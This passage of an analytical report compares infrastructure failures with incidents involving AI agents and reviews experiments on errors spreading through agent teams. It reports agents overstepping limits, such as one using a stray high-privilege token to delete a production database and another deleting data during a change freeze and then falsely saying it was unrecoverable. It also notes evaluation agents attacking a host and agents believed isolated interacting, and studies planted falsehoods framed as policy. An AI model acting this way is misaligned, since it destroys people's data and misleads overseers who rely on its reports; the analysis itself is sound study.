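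The FAA stopped departures before it understood the fault. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026), Bedford recalls that the agency knew only that the system was overloaded and that lives would be at risk if it failed. Stopping departures left controllers with fewer aircraft to handle on their remaining equipment. Nearly 3,500 aircraft were already in the air, and controllers used the radio frequencies and radar feeds that still worked to bring them down safely. Knight Capital's staff, by contrast, tried to repair their system while it was still trading.

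The ground stop preserved safety but led to more than 18,000 cancelled flights over three days, affecting over 1.5 million passengers, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*. Airlines had little slack of their own, and the stop left aircraft and crews in the wrong places for the next day's schedule.

### The data centers that left the grid

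On the evening of 10 July 2024, demand on Virginia's power grid fell by about 1,500 megawatts, more than a large nuclear reactor produces. The main account is *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published in January 2025 by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid. The review gives the location only as the eastern grid, but PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and neighbouring areas, places the event in the territory of the utility Dominion Energy.

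The incident began when a lightning arrester failed on a 230,000-volt line and caused a permanent short circuit. Automatic equipment disconnected the line within a fraction of a second, as it should. Because many faults on power lines clear by themselves, the equipment tried to reconnect the line three times at each end. The fault remained, so each attempt caused another short circuit. Two attempts coincided, so the area had six short circuits in 82 seconds, including the first. Each lasted between 42 and 66 thousandths of a second, and the voltage nearby fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

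Data centers protect their computers and cooling from voltage dips by switching to batteries or generators. Many return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers, but some also count the dips. After a set number within a set time, typically three in a minute, they stay on backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. In this incident, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts of data center load left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours.

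The utility's equipment had disconnected none of this load. NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between two automatic schemes, one that repeatedly tried to re-energize the line and one that disconnected the load after repeated dips. No one-minute period contained more than four dips, so a scheme set to disconnect at the fifth dip within a minute would have kept the load connected. That setting would also have exposed the data center's equipment to more disturbances, which its owner wanted to avoid.

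Suddenly losing demand can be as much of a problem for a grid as losing a power station, because generators are then producing too much power and the frequency and voltage rise. In this case the frequency rose only slightly, from 60 to 60.047 cycles per second, and settled in about four minutes. The voltage reached 107 percent of its nominal value, and operators switched off voltage-support equipment. NERC found no serious danger to the grid but warned that the risk would increase as data centers grew.

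Ordinary power equipment disconnected these buildings, and it would have done the same whatever their computers were running. The failure therefore did not involve an AI agent, although some of the buildings may have been running AI programs.

### The larger repeat in July 2026

PJM recorded another loss of about 1,500 megawatts of load in the same area in February 2025, and a much larger one on 22 July 2026. In the July event, a mechanical failure took a line in Northern Virginia out of service, the protection system cleared the fault normally, and 2,970 megawatts of data center load moved to backup power. The sudden drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts, the largest such loss in its history.

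The second wave resulted from a feedback loop of the kind described earlier. It was 37 percent as large as the first, which implies a loop gain of about 0.37 for that round. PJM does not report a third wave. The gain would have to reach 1, nearly three times that level, before the disconnections could sustain themselves. One event gives little idea of how the gain might change, though, and it could well rise if more equipment with similar settings is connected in the same area. PJM's operators brought the balance between supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, and the standard allows 30.

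Between the two events, NERC issued an alert in September 2025 and found from the replies that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for this type of load. According to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*, grid models could not predict how 77 percent of the data center load that NERC evaluated would behave in a disturbance. NERC issued its highest level of alert in May 2026. But Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) notes that companies faced no penalty for ignoring the actions NERC called essential.

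Six days before the July event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit mandatory standards by the end of 2026. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that the proposed rules would cover computing loads of 50 megawatts or more connected at 100,000 volts or above. NERC submitted its proposals in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). PJM expected this first set to omit the requirement most relevant to the Virginia events, that data centers stay connected through brief dips. It expected standards on that in 2027, three years after the event that revealed the problem.

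### Applying the criteria

The table below applies the criteria introduced earlier to the three failures.

| Case | Anticipated? | Visible at the time? | Time to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, 2025 | Only in part, since AWS had guarded against some collisions between Enactors | The symptoms were, but engineers took 50 minutes to find the source | None before the addresses vanished, and at most about two and a half hours before the leases had run out |
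| Ground stop, 2026 | Apparently not, though the inquiry is unfinished | Controllers saw signals drop out but could not see why | Enough to keep aircraft safe, too little to avoid grounding them |
| Virginia load loss, 2024 | Not by the grid's operators | Operators saw the load disappear but not the settings responsible | 16 seconds before most of the load left |

The AWS outage best fits the idea of a system accident. An unusual delay, an outdated check and a routine clean-up combined in a way that AWS had not foreseen. The lease collapse was also unexpected, and AWS had no procedure for handling it. AWS mentions no earlier warning about either problem, but someone inside the company may have warned of them. Outsiders would need the design documents and test results to find out.

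The ground stop is harder to classify while its cause is in dispute. The failed attempt on 21 October was a warning that something was wrong at El Dorado, but not that one router could disrupt 17 control centers. Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) quotes Bedford as saying that the agency had learned about a vulnerability. If investigators find that L3Harris or the FAA already knew how such a flood could spread, the event would count as a component failure accident, however confusing it was for controllers.

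On the Virginia failure, the electrical engineer Shalin Savalia argues in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026) that failing to coordinate two protection schemes is the oldest mistake in his field, one that engineers train to prevent. Knowing this general risk did not necessarily make the Virginia failure predictable, because grid operators could not see the settings inside their customers' buildings. The 2024 event also caused no serious damage, so by Perrow's definition it was a near miss rather than an accident.

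The July 2026 event belongs in a different category from the 2024 event, although the two look alike. Before the 2026 event, NERC had published a description of how data centers could leave the grid together during a fault that the grid itself handled correctly. Only the second wave of disconnections, caused by high voltage from the first, was arguably new, and NERC's review had at least warned that voltage would rise. Once someone has explained an interaction publicly, its recurrence is evidence of slow organizational action more than of the limits of foresight.

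### When redundancy and protection took part

The AWS outage supports Perrow's warning about safety devices, because the first fault required redundancy. One Enactor overwrote another's newer plan, which could not have happened with a single Enactor applying plans in order. But if a single Enactor had stopped, no updates would have gone out. AWS accepted a rarer, less visible risk to reduce a common and obvious one, which may have been the right choice even though it led to this outage. Extra copies also add possible interactions faster than they add capacity. Doubling the number of Enactors from three to six would increase the number of pairs that could collide from three to 15.

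A smaller fault in AWS's customer support site shows that a safeguard can also fail by not covering incorrect data. The site switched to a different region when DynamoDB failed, as AWS had intended. AWS had also designed it to bypass a system that held account information if that system did not respond successfully. The system did respond, but with invalid information, so the bypass did not take effect and the site locked out legitimate customers for nearly three hours.

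Redundancy's role in the ground stop is less certain. Bedford said the flood began on a backup line, which would mean the trouble spread through the spare connection. Controllers also had problems on both their primary and backup lines. L3Harris's public explanation does not mention a backup line, and the inquiry may still lead to a different account.

A ground stop hit the two main Dallas airports in September 2025. American Airlines said two cut fiber cables had affected both the primary and secondary data paths, and the FAA blamed L3Harris for not ensuring that the backups worked, according to CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*. The redundancy in Dallas failed to help, but if Bedford is right about El Dorado, the backup there made matters worse, and testing whether the spare line could carry traffic would not have revealed the danger.

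In Virginia, protection accounts for almost the whole event. The original fault was a broken arrester on one line, and everything after that was equipment protecting something. Savalia stresses that no individual setting was wrong. Switching to batteries costs a data center almost nothing, while a loss of power to its computers can be very expensive, so a cautious setting makes sense for the owner. Companies then copied the same designs from site to site, and equipment with similar settings responded to the same dip at the same time. (Savalia works on data center power at AWS, though he writes in a personal capacity, and he is criticizing his own industry.)

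The trading firms that withdrew during the flash crash protected themselves in much the same way. In both cases the harm from the safeguard fell mostly on others, so its owner had little reason to look for it. A test at a single data center would not have revealed the problem either, because the building would have switched to its batteries and kept working.

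## Failures in which AI agents took part

Since 2025, companies and their customers have also reported failures in which an AI agent carried out the harmful step, recommended it, or stopped and waited for a person. Any argument that agents create a new kind of risk has to depend on reports like these, but many come from companies defending their products or from unnamed employees. It helps to compare the agent's behavior in each report with what a fixed script, or a person with the same access, would have done.

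### The Kiro incident at AWS

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending on Amazon's cloud, was interrupted. Amazon called the event extremely limited and said it affected one service in one of 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. GeekWire reported that the region was in mainland China.

Four people told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" in which a customer-facing system ran. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* cites the newspaper's finding that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. It says the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", that Kiro requests authorization by default, and that an AI tool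 was involved only by coincidence.

The Financial Times and Amazon explain the missing approval step differently. The Financial Times reports that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers using them, with the same permissions, and that the engineer did not need the second person's approval that such changes normally require. If so, the agent could make the change before a colleague had a chance to object. Amazon says that a wrongly configured role let the change through, and that an engineer typing commands by hand could have caused the same interruption.

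Both accounts can be true. Permissions determine which actions are possible, but a person or agent still chooses among them. Amazon's argument addresses only the permissions. An engineer with the same access could also have deleted the environment, but might have hesitated. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That is the right comparison, but its public reply contains no figures. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live production systems. According to The Decoder, this fits poorly with blaming the user, but a second reviewer is a sensible safeguard against careless people as well as agents.

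The newspaper reported a second incident, involving another Amazon coding tool, Q Developer. A senior AWS employee called the two outages "small but entirely foreseeable" because engineers had let the agent work without intervention. Amazon later told GeekWire that the second incident happened outside AWS.

### Deleted databases

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes three cases in which coding agents deleted live databases. In July 2025, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with an agent from the coding platform Replit. The agent deleted the application's database during a declared freeze on changes, then told him that he could not restore it, but the platform's rollback function worked. He could have lost the data if he had believed the agent and given up.

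In February 2026, an AI agent was moving DataTalks.Club's infrastructure to a new setup. It ran a command that removes the cloud resources listed in a file, but the file was out of date, and the command deleted the live database and its automatic backups. AWS support found an internal copy, and the data was back a day later. Ordinary automation can make this kind of mistake too, as AWS's software did when it applied an outdated plan to DynamoDB's addresses.

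The third case, in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, depended more on the agent's discretion. An agent was working on a task in a test environment when a credential didn't match. It found an access token in an unrelated file, with far more authority than the task needed, and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. The volume held both the live database and its backups, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a single request to Railway removed them together. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*, which relies on the founder's account, puts the disruption at more than 30 hours.

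A fixed script would most likely have stopped with an error message when its credential failed. The agent looked for another way to finish the job, which is largely why people use agents, and so created an unplanned link between a test and the live database. Perrow counted improvised substitutes as a strength of loosely coupled systems, but here the substitute was a password that let the agent past a barrier that had worked.

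Nobody could have intervened during those nine seconds, but the data stayed recoverable for much longer. In all three cases, the instructions to the agent did not stop it, and the data survived in a layer the agent could not reach.

Other deletions also suggest that the harm depends mostly on backups. In October 2026, sources told the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a television season. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. Its program director also said the backup system had failed. The raw footage survived, but Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that the premiere moved from 22 November to 2027. By contrast, a law professor who had asked Claude to correct some page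 numbers lost a year of lecture notes and his current syllabus but recovered them from Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

### Amazon's retail outages

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents within a week in March 2026. During one of them, a six-hour outage on 5 March, shoppers could not pay, see prices or open their accounts (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*).

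An internal Amazon document prepared for a meeting about the outages originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone removed the reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. Amazon replied publicly that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems then let the mistake spread further than it should have.

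These statements conflict less than they seem to. The draft covered several months and any change made with AI assistance, while Amazon's reply covered one week, and in it Amazon specifically denied that AI had written the code. Outsiders can't tell whether the deletion corrected an error or avoided embarrassment. Amazon also acknowledged that the outages varied in impact and duration but did not identify the one that involved AI, so it could have been the six-hour outage or a much smaller one.

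The tool in the wiki case was barely an agent in the sense used here, because a person made the change. Companies often rely on this arrangement for safety, but the person needs an independent way to judge the advice. An engineer who opens an old wiki page may notice its date. A fluent answer based on the same page can omit the date, and then the engineer can't see the link between a neglected document and the live website. Amazon's post does not mention whether the tool showed its source.

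Job cuts are a rival explanation. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that engineers blamed them for a rise in the number of urgent incidents their units handled each day, though Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more outages. Fewer staff would mean less slack with or without AI tools. AI might also contribute indirectly. In an interview for Rogelberg's *‘Proceed with caution’* (2026), the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik warns that producing code faster can disrupt how a company checks and deploys it.

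### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of Waymo's driverless taxis spent some time in the affected area. Their software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can safely proceed, then waits for an answer.

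Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator in a filing that the trouble began at about 5 p.m., when requests rose well above their usual volume and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. It logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96 percent ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo said traffic jams and other drivers caused some of the stops.

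The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it first deployed the cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. Each request was reasonable on its own, but all the cars relied on the same pool of people to respond. The earlier queue model assumed that items arrive independently, whereas a blackout causes many cars to send requests at once.

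Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026, about 70 remote workers were on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The number on duty during the blackout may have differed.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 800 cars share a pool of 20 remote workers, each request takes a worker one minute to answer, and a car stays stopped until it gets its answer. The workers can answer at most 20 requests a minute. Once the pool is saturated, answering one request from every car takes 40 minutes, so the average stop lasts 40 minutes minus the average time a car drives between requests.

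| Driving time between requests | Average stop | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | About 1 minute | About 13 |
| 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 200 |
| 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 400 |
| 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 600 |

Hardly any cars wait if they need help once an hour, but half the fleet is standing still if they need it three times an hour. The queue stops growing only because a stationary car makes no new requests. Doubling the staff to 40 would nearly eliminate the queue in the third row, but about two-thirds of the staff would have nothing to do on a normal day.

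Real traffic could make the problem worse, because stopped cars obstruct others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith observes that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. He also speculates that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone would.

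Waymo's phone line for emergency services was overloaded. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., San Francisco's dispatchers called it 31 times and spent most of two and a half hours on hold, according to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). One call lasted 53 minutes. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Most reports of trouble came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, which suggests that stopping new rides did little to clear the cars already in the road.

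The agency identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes it missed many more, because staff were too busy to record them. But it acknowledges that the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the power cut, which increased emergency calls by about 40 percent.

Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that this appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. His view fits the evidence, and ordinary software with a rule to stop and ask would have produced the same queue. The case is therefore better evidence about shared human approval than about an agent's judgement. The approval step was the bottleneck here, unlike in the Kiro incident, which had no such step.

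Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in cars' requests for help. It can also tell the whole fleet about a regional outage so that cars don't have to ask for help at traffic lights that have lost power (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This shortens the queue of requests but removes a check, so the safety of the change depends on how well the software handles those intersections alone.

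### Which of these were system accidents?

The table applies the three criteria to the best-documented cases.

| Case | Anticipated? | Visible at the time? | Time to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro, 2025 | In general, since such changes normally needed a second approval | Unknown | Unknown before the deletion, then reportedly 13 hours of interruption |
| Amazon's wiki error, 2026 | Unknown | Probably not to the engineer, who trusted the advice | Unknown |
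| Waymo, 2025 | In part, since Waymo had planned for dark signals but not for so many requests | Waymo saw requests rise but had no automatic alert for it | About 55 minutes from the surge to the suspension |
| PocketOS, 2026 | Apparently not | No, the token was in an unrelated file | Nine seconds |

PocketOS is the best candidate for a system accident. The mismatched credential, the stray token, the immediate deletion and the backups on the same volume together caused an outage that none would have caused alone. A coding agent had deleted a live database in the Replit case nine months earlier, but that warning was too general to have led anyone to this particular token.

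The Kiro incident looks more like a component failure. On either account, someone or something with too much access deleted an environment, which stopped the service that needed it. The damage may have stayed small because few other services are likely to depend on a tool that reports spending.

Smith and a colleague, who weren't responsible for Waymo's system, had called for emergency plans that accounted for remote staff being overwhelmed. Waymo also had a more direct warning about its hotline. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) said that in June 2025 dispatchers made five calls, lasting 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response, and that Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

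The table omits the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 because it was not an honest mistake of the kind discussed here. During a security evaluation, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About a week after the attack ended, OpenAI recognized that its agents had taken part. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, later reported that agents believed to be isolated had been interacting.

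### What public records leave out

Several groups have tried to count such failures. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) started with 3,754 records from two public repositories of AI incidents and found 979 possible agent cases, of which 695 remained after duplicates and unsuitable records were removed. The security company Cyera examined 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026. According to RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, a Russian news report on the study, 344 of these concerned companies and 137 involved real damage, including 65 cases of deleted data.

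These numbers don't measure how often agents fail, because they depend on what people choose to publish. People are more likely to write about a database deleted in nine seconds than about a mistake that an engineer quickly reversed, and few report the faults that an agent caught in time. Deletions therefore probably make up a larger share of the published records than of all agent errors.

*Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) is closer to everyday operations. It covers 150 failures in systems with at least two interacting AI components, 53 of them from companies' anonymized reports. Cascading timeouts accounted for 10 of the failures, endless retries and deadlocks for 9, and agents starved of resources under load for 8. These 27 cases resemble the overload that followed the AWS outage. But the study included only incidents with a documented root cause, so it may have missed the confusing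 failures that matter most to Perrow's theory.

Databases also differ in what they count as an incident. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) separates harm that happened from attacks that researchers have only demonstrated. It points out that general repositories don't consistently record details that investigators need to work out how a failure spread, such as an agent's credentials and tool access.

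Records of these failures can present disputed claims as facts. The OECD's AI-generated entry *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) attributes the outages to inadequate review of AI-generated code and lists AWS among the affected services. Amazon denies both claims. A page by San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) refers to more than 1,500 stalled Waymo robotaxis, but Waymo's filing reports that many stops, involving at most 829 cars.

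The companies hold most of the information that could settle such questions. At a hearing on 9 January 2026, Waymo acknowledged only a "small number of instances" in which its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It said its data on stops was confidential, then released the total three weeks later. In March it still declined to tell the city how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic. None of the seven companies that answered a US senator's questions disclosed how often remote staff intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

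Even if companies disclosed every failure, readers could not isolate AI's contribution without also knowing how much work agents do. Suppose a company makes 10,000 software changes in a month and has ten outages. If agents made 6,000 of the changes and took part in six of the outages, they did no worse than people. If they made only 1,000 changes and took part in three outages, their failure rate was almost four times people's, even though they took no part in most of the outages. Amazon's statement that only one recent incident involved AI tools is therefore weak evidence of whether those tools are safer or riskier than engineers working alone. A fair comparison would also have to compare similar tasks, since a company may give agents the routine changes and leave the dangerous ones to people.

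## Experiments on errors passing between AI agents

Researchers can't tell from public records how often agents pass on one another's mistakes, because nobody counts the mistakes that aren't passed on. In an experiment, they can put a known error into a team of agents, follow it from message to message, and repeat the run with the agents arranged differently. The agents in these teams run on language models and read one another's output, which lets them divide up a job but also means that mistakes can spread from one agent to the next.

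### How a planted falsehood spreads

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted one false statement in one agent and tracked the share of agents that adopted it. An agent counted as adopting the statement if its output repeated it as true or depended on it, but not if it mentioned the statement only to reject it.

Their model works in rounds. Suppose an agent reads messages from several others that have already adopted the statement, and each message has the same chance, β, of passing it on. The agent escapes only if every contact fails, so

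chance of adopting = 1 − (1 − β)ⁿ,

where *n* is the number of contacts. At a 30 percent chance per contact, three contacts give 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657, or about 66 percent, and ten give 97 percent. The full version also allows for senders that may not have adopted the statement yet, and for agents that drop it again at a rate δ.

The formula treats the contacts as independent, which is doubtful when several agents run on the same model. If three messages repeat the same wording, an agent that ignored the first may well ignore the other two, in which case the chance stays near 30 percent.

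Xie and colleagues tested the formula on teams of five agents, running each layout 20 times for up to five rounds. They tracked a random codeword instead of a false statement. In a chain, where each agent reads only the one before it, the fitted chance of the codeword passing at each contact was 92 percent. In a mesh, where every agent reads every other, it was 37 percent, but four such contacts give an 84 percent chance in one round. The codeword ended up in 92 percent of agents in the chain and 98 percent in the mesh, and the fitted curves followed the data closely. But a codeword is neither true nor false, so the agents had no reason to reject it. The test therefore supports the formula as a description of copying, but doesn't establish how well it describes correction.

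For the main experiment, Xie and colleagues used six frameworks, which are software kits for building teams of agents. In each framework, they inserted into one agent's instructions a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved.

| Layout | Framework | Agents | Average share adopting by the end | How the notice spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, in which work passes down a line | MetaGPT | 4 | 100% | One agent at a time |
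| Chain | LangChain | 4 | 89% | One agent at a time |
| Star, in which workers report to a coordinator | LangGraph | 4 | 100% | A jump once the coordinator adopted it |
| Star | CrewAI | 4 | 100% | A jump once the coordinator adopted it |
| Mesh, in which everyone shares one conversation | AutoGen | 3 | 100% | Almost at once |
| Mesh | CAMEL | 3 | 100% | Almost at once |

Several of these teams included a reviewer, but the reviewers did not reliably stop the notice. The notice sat in an agent's instructions, which developers design models to follow, so this result is less alarming than it looks. In a separate experiment, Xie and colleagues put false claims into ordinary messages, with 60 runs for each combination of framework, task type and wording. A plainly worded claim rarely reached the team's final result, except when MetaGPT worked on mathematics problems, where it did so in 46.7 percent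 of runs. When the message presented the same kind of claim as company policy or an urgent security fix, the claim reached the final result in 77 to 100 percent of runs in five frameworks and 32 to 52 percent in CrewAI. Wording therefore had a large effect. Layout explained less than the table suggests, since CrewAI and LangGraph both use a star layout but behaved very differently.

The model also gives a version of the loop gain introduced earlier. While few agents have adopted the statement, its share grows each round by a factor of about

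1 − δ + βρ,

where ρ measures how much the layout lets messages circulate. It is 3 for four agents that all read each other and about 1.7 for a coordinator with three workers. In AutoGen's mesh, the fitted values were 0.26 for β and 0.10 for δ, which gives a gain of 0.90 + 0.78 = 1.68.

In a one-way chain, ρ is zero because no message returns to an earlier agent. The gain is then no higher than 1, yet the notice still reached almost every agent in the chains. An error can spoil everything after it in a single pass, without feedback, so a designer who checked only for gains above 1 would miss it. Xie and colleagues call their criterion a heuristic rather than a calibrated predictor of risk.

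### The price of stopping it

Xie and colleagues then built a safeguard that intercepts messages between agents. It breaks each message into separate claims, compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed, and sends the message back for rewriting if any claim contradicts the record. If a claim is new but doesn't contradict the record, the response depends on the setting. "Speed" passes it on with a warning label, "Balanced" checks it only if it comes from an influential agent such as a coordinator, and "Strict" checks every new claim.

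The experiments tested one framework from each layout. The table shows averages across all the tests. For comparison, it includes self-review, in which each agent rereads its own message before sending it. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads or writes, and they largely determine what a run costs.

| Safeguard | Runs whose result avoided the false claim | Runs that also produced usable work | Tokens per successful run | Seconds per successful run |
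|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

Most of the benefit came from Speed, the setting that used the fewest tokens. Going from Speed to Strict multiplied token use by 2.7 and added over a minute, while raising the share of successful runs by five percentage points. These figures are averages, and results were worse in LangGraph when the message described the claim as a security fix. Even Strict then let the claim through in almost a quarter of runs.

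Two rival safeguards kept the false claim out of more than three-quarters of results, but mostly by stopping the job. Only 11 percent of runs with one safeguard and 16 percent with the other produced usable work.

The safeguard did almost nothing when Xie and colleagues let it check claims but not block them. Only 3.1 percent of runs avoided the false claim, compared with 2.2 percent without the safeguard, and the agents used nearly five times as many tokens. This matters for monitors that add less overhead, such as the one in *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026). It reportedly adds less than 1 percent to running time, but a person or another system must still act on its warnings.

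The safeguard also seems to slow the spread rather than end it. In AutoGen's mesh it cut β from 0.26 to 0.05, which lowers the gain from 1.68 to about 1.15. That is still above 1. At 1.15 the share of agents with the false claim doubles about every five rounds, whereas at 1.68 it doubles in less than a round and a half. In these short runs the difference was enough to reduce the final share from 76 percent to 17 percent under Speed and 8 percent under Strict. A team that kept talking for days might need something more. (The fitted values are rough, so the true gain under the safeguard could be on either side of 1.)

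The safeguard is a buffer in the sense used earlier. It adds a minute or two per job, far less than a human review would, and a person could hardly have done the same work in time because an unprotected run lasted only about 41 seconds on average. But the safeguard needs a source of truth, and Xie and colleagues built a knowledge base for the tasks to provide one. Few companies have a reliable list of facts about their own systems. Amazon's wiki, for example, was outdated.

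### Errors that later agents corrected

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) got a much more encouraging result from errors that nobody had planted. They studied hallucinations, false or unsupported statements that a language model presents as fact. They ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten subjects including photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each agent read the question and all earlier answers, then wrote its own answer.

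Software split each answer into single claims and scored them by comparison with reference facts and by a language model's judgement. The score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The average score fell from 0.413 to 0.345 in the two-agent chains and from 0.422 to 0.272 in the three-agent chains. Jamshidi and colleagues divide the last score by the first to get an amplification factor, which was about 0.84 for two agents and 0.64 for three. The experimental plan lists chains of five and seven agents and runs with planted errors, but the paper gives no results for them, so it doesn't show whether the improvement continues in longer chains.

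Following individual claims from one agent to the next gives a fuller picture.

| What happened to the claim | First to second agent | Second to third agent |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 31.8% | 38.6% |
| Weakened, so closer to the facts | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| Error kept | 24.7% | 17.9% |
| Error made worse | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| Deleted | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| Overcorrected, so a true claim was lost or distorted | 3.4% | 4.1% |
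| Changed in meaning | 2.1% | 1.3% |

Across both hand-overs, the chains removed errors faster than they added them, with corrections outnumbering worsened errors by nearly five to one. About a fifth of the claims remained wrong, which is a serious rate for a company that acts on the answer.

The three-agent chains also removed some true claims, and their factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Deleted and overcorrected claims probably account for much of this loss, though an answer that makes fewer claims also has fewer chances to be wrong. A single agent that looked up documents before answering scored worse on hallucination, at 0.352, but better on accuracy, at 0.815, so it may be a better choice than the three-agent chain for someone who needs a complete answer.

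The main runs also leave it unclear whether the score fell because the answer was passed along or simply because the last model scores better. Each model's average score matches the average for its position, which suggests that GPT-5.3 went first every time, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. Another test used all six orders of the three models, and GPT-5.3 scored 0.418 when it went first and 0.326 or 0.338 when it went last. A change of model can't explain that improvement of about 0.09, which compares with a total fall of 0.15 in the main three-agent runs. Reading earlier answers therefore seems to help, although the choice of the last model matters too.

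Errors most likely faded here and spread in the other experiment because the agents could check only one of the two kinds of error. A model's training data covers photosynthesis, so the model can recognize a false claim about chloroplasts, but the data doesn't show whether a company moved a data source last week. If this explanation is right, a chain of agents will be good at correcting textbook mistakes and poor at correcting mistakes about local conditions, which are the kind the agents in the previous section made.

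### Independent agents and central coordinators

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks, including web browsing, financial analysis, game planning and software repair. Every arrangement had the same prompts, tools and computing budget, so the agents in a team had to divide resources that a single agent could use alone.

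In teams of independent agents, which work separately and have their results combined at the end, errors reportedly grew by a factor of 17.2. With a central coordinator that checked the work, the factor was 4.4. Both figures describe errors within the traces, the step-by-step records of what the agents did. A team's failure rate on whole tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's. An independent team could fail 17 times as often as a single agent only if the single agent failed on fewer than 6 percent of tasks, because no failure rate can exceed 100 percent.

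*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) offers a simple explanation of why independent work multiplies failures at all. Suppose *n* agents each do one part of a job, each part has an error with probability *p*, and a single bad part spoils the result. The job then fails with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With five agents and a 2 percent error rate, the job fails 9.6 percent of the time, or 4.8 times as often as a single agent. If a coordinator catches three-quarters of the errors, the job fails only about 2.5 percent of the time. The multiple can't exceed the number of agents, so reaching 17.2 would take at least 18 agents. This is another sign that the 17.2 figure measures something other than failed jobs. In this model, errors don't pass between agents. Without a coordinator, the failure rate rises because each agent adds another chance of a mistake that nobody checks for.

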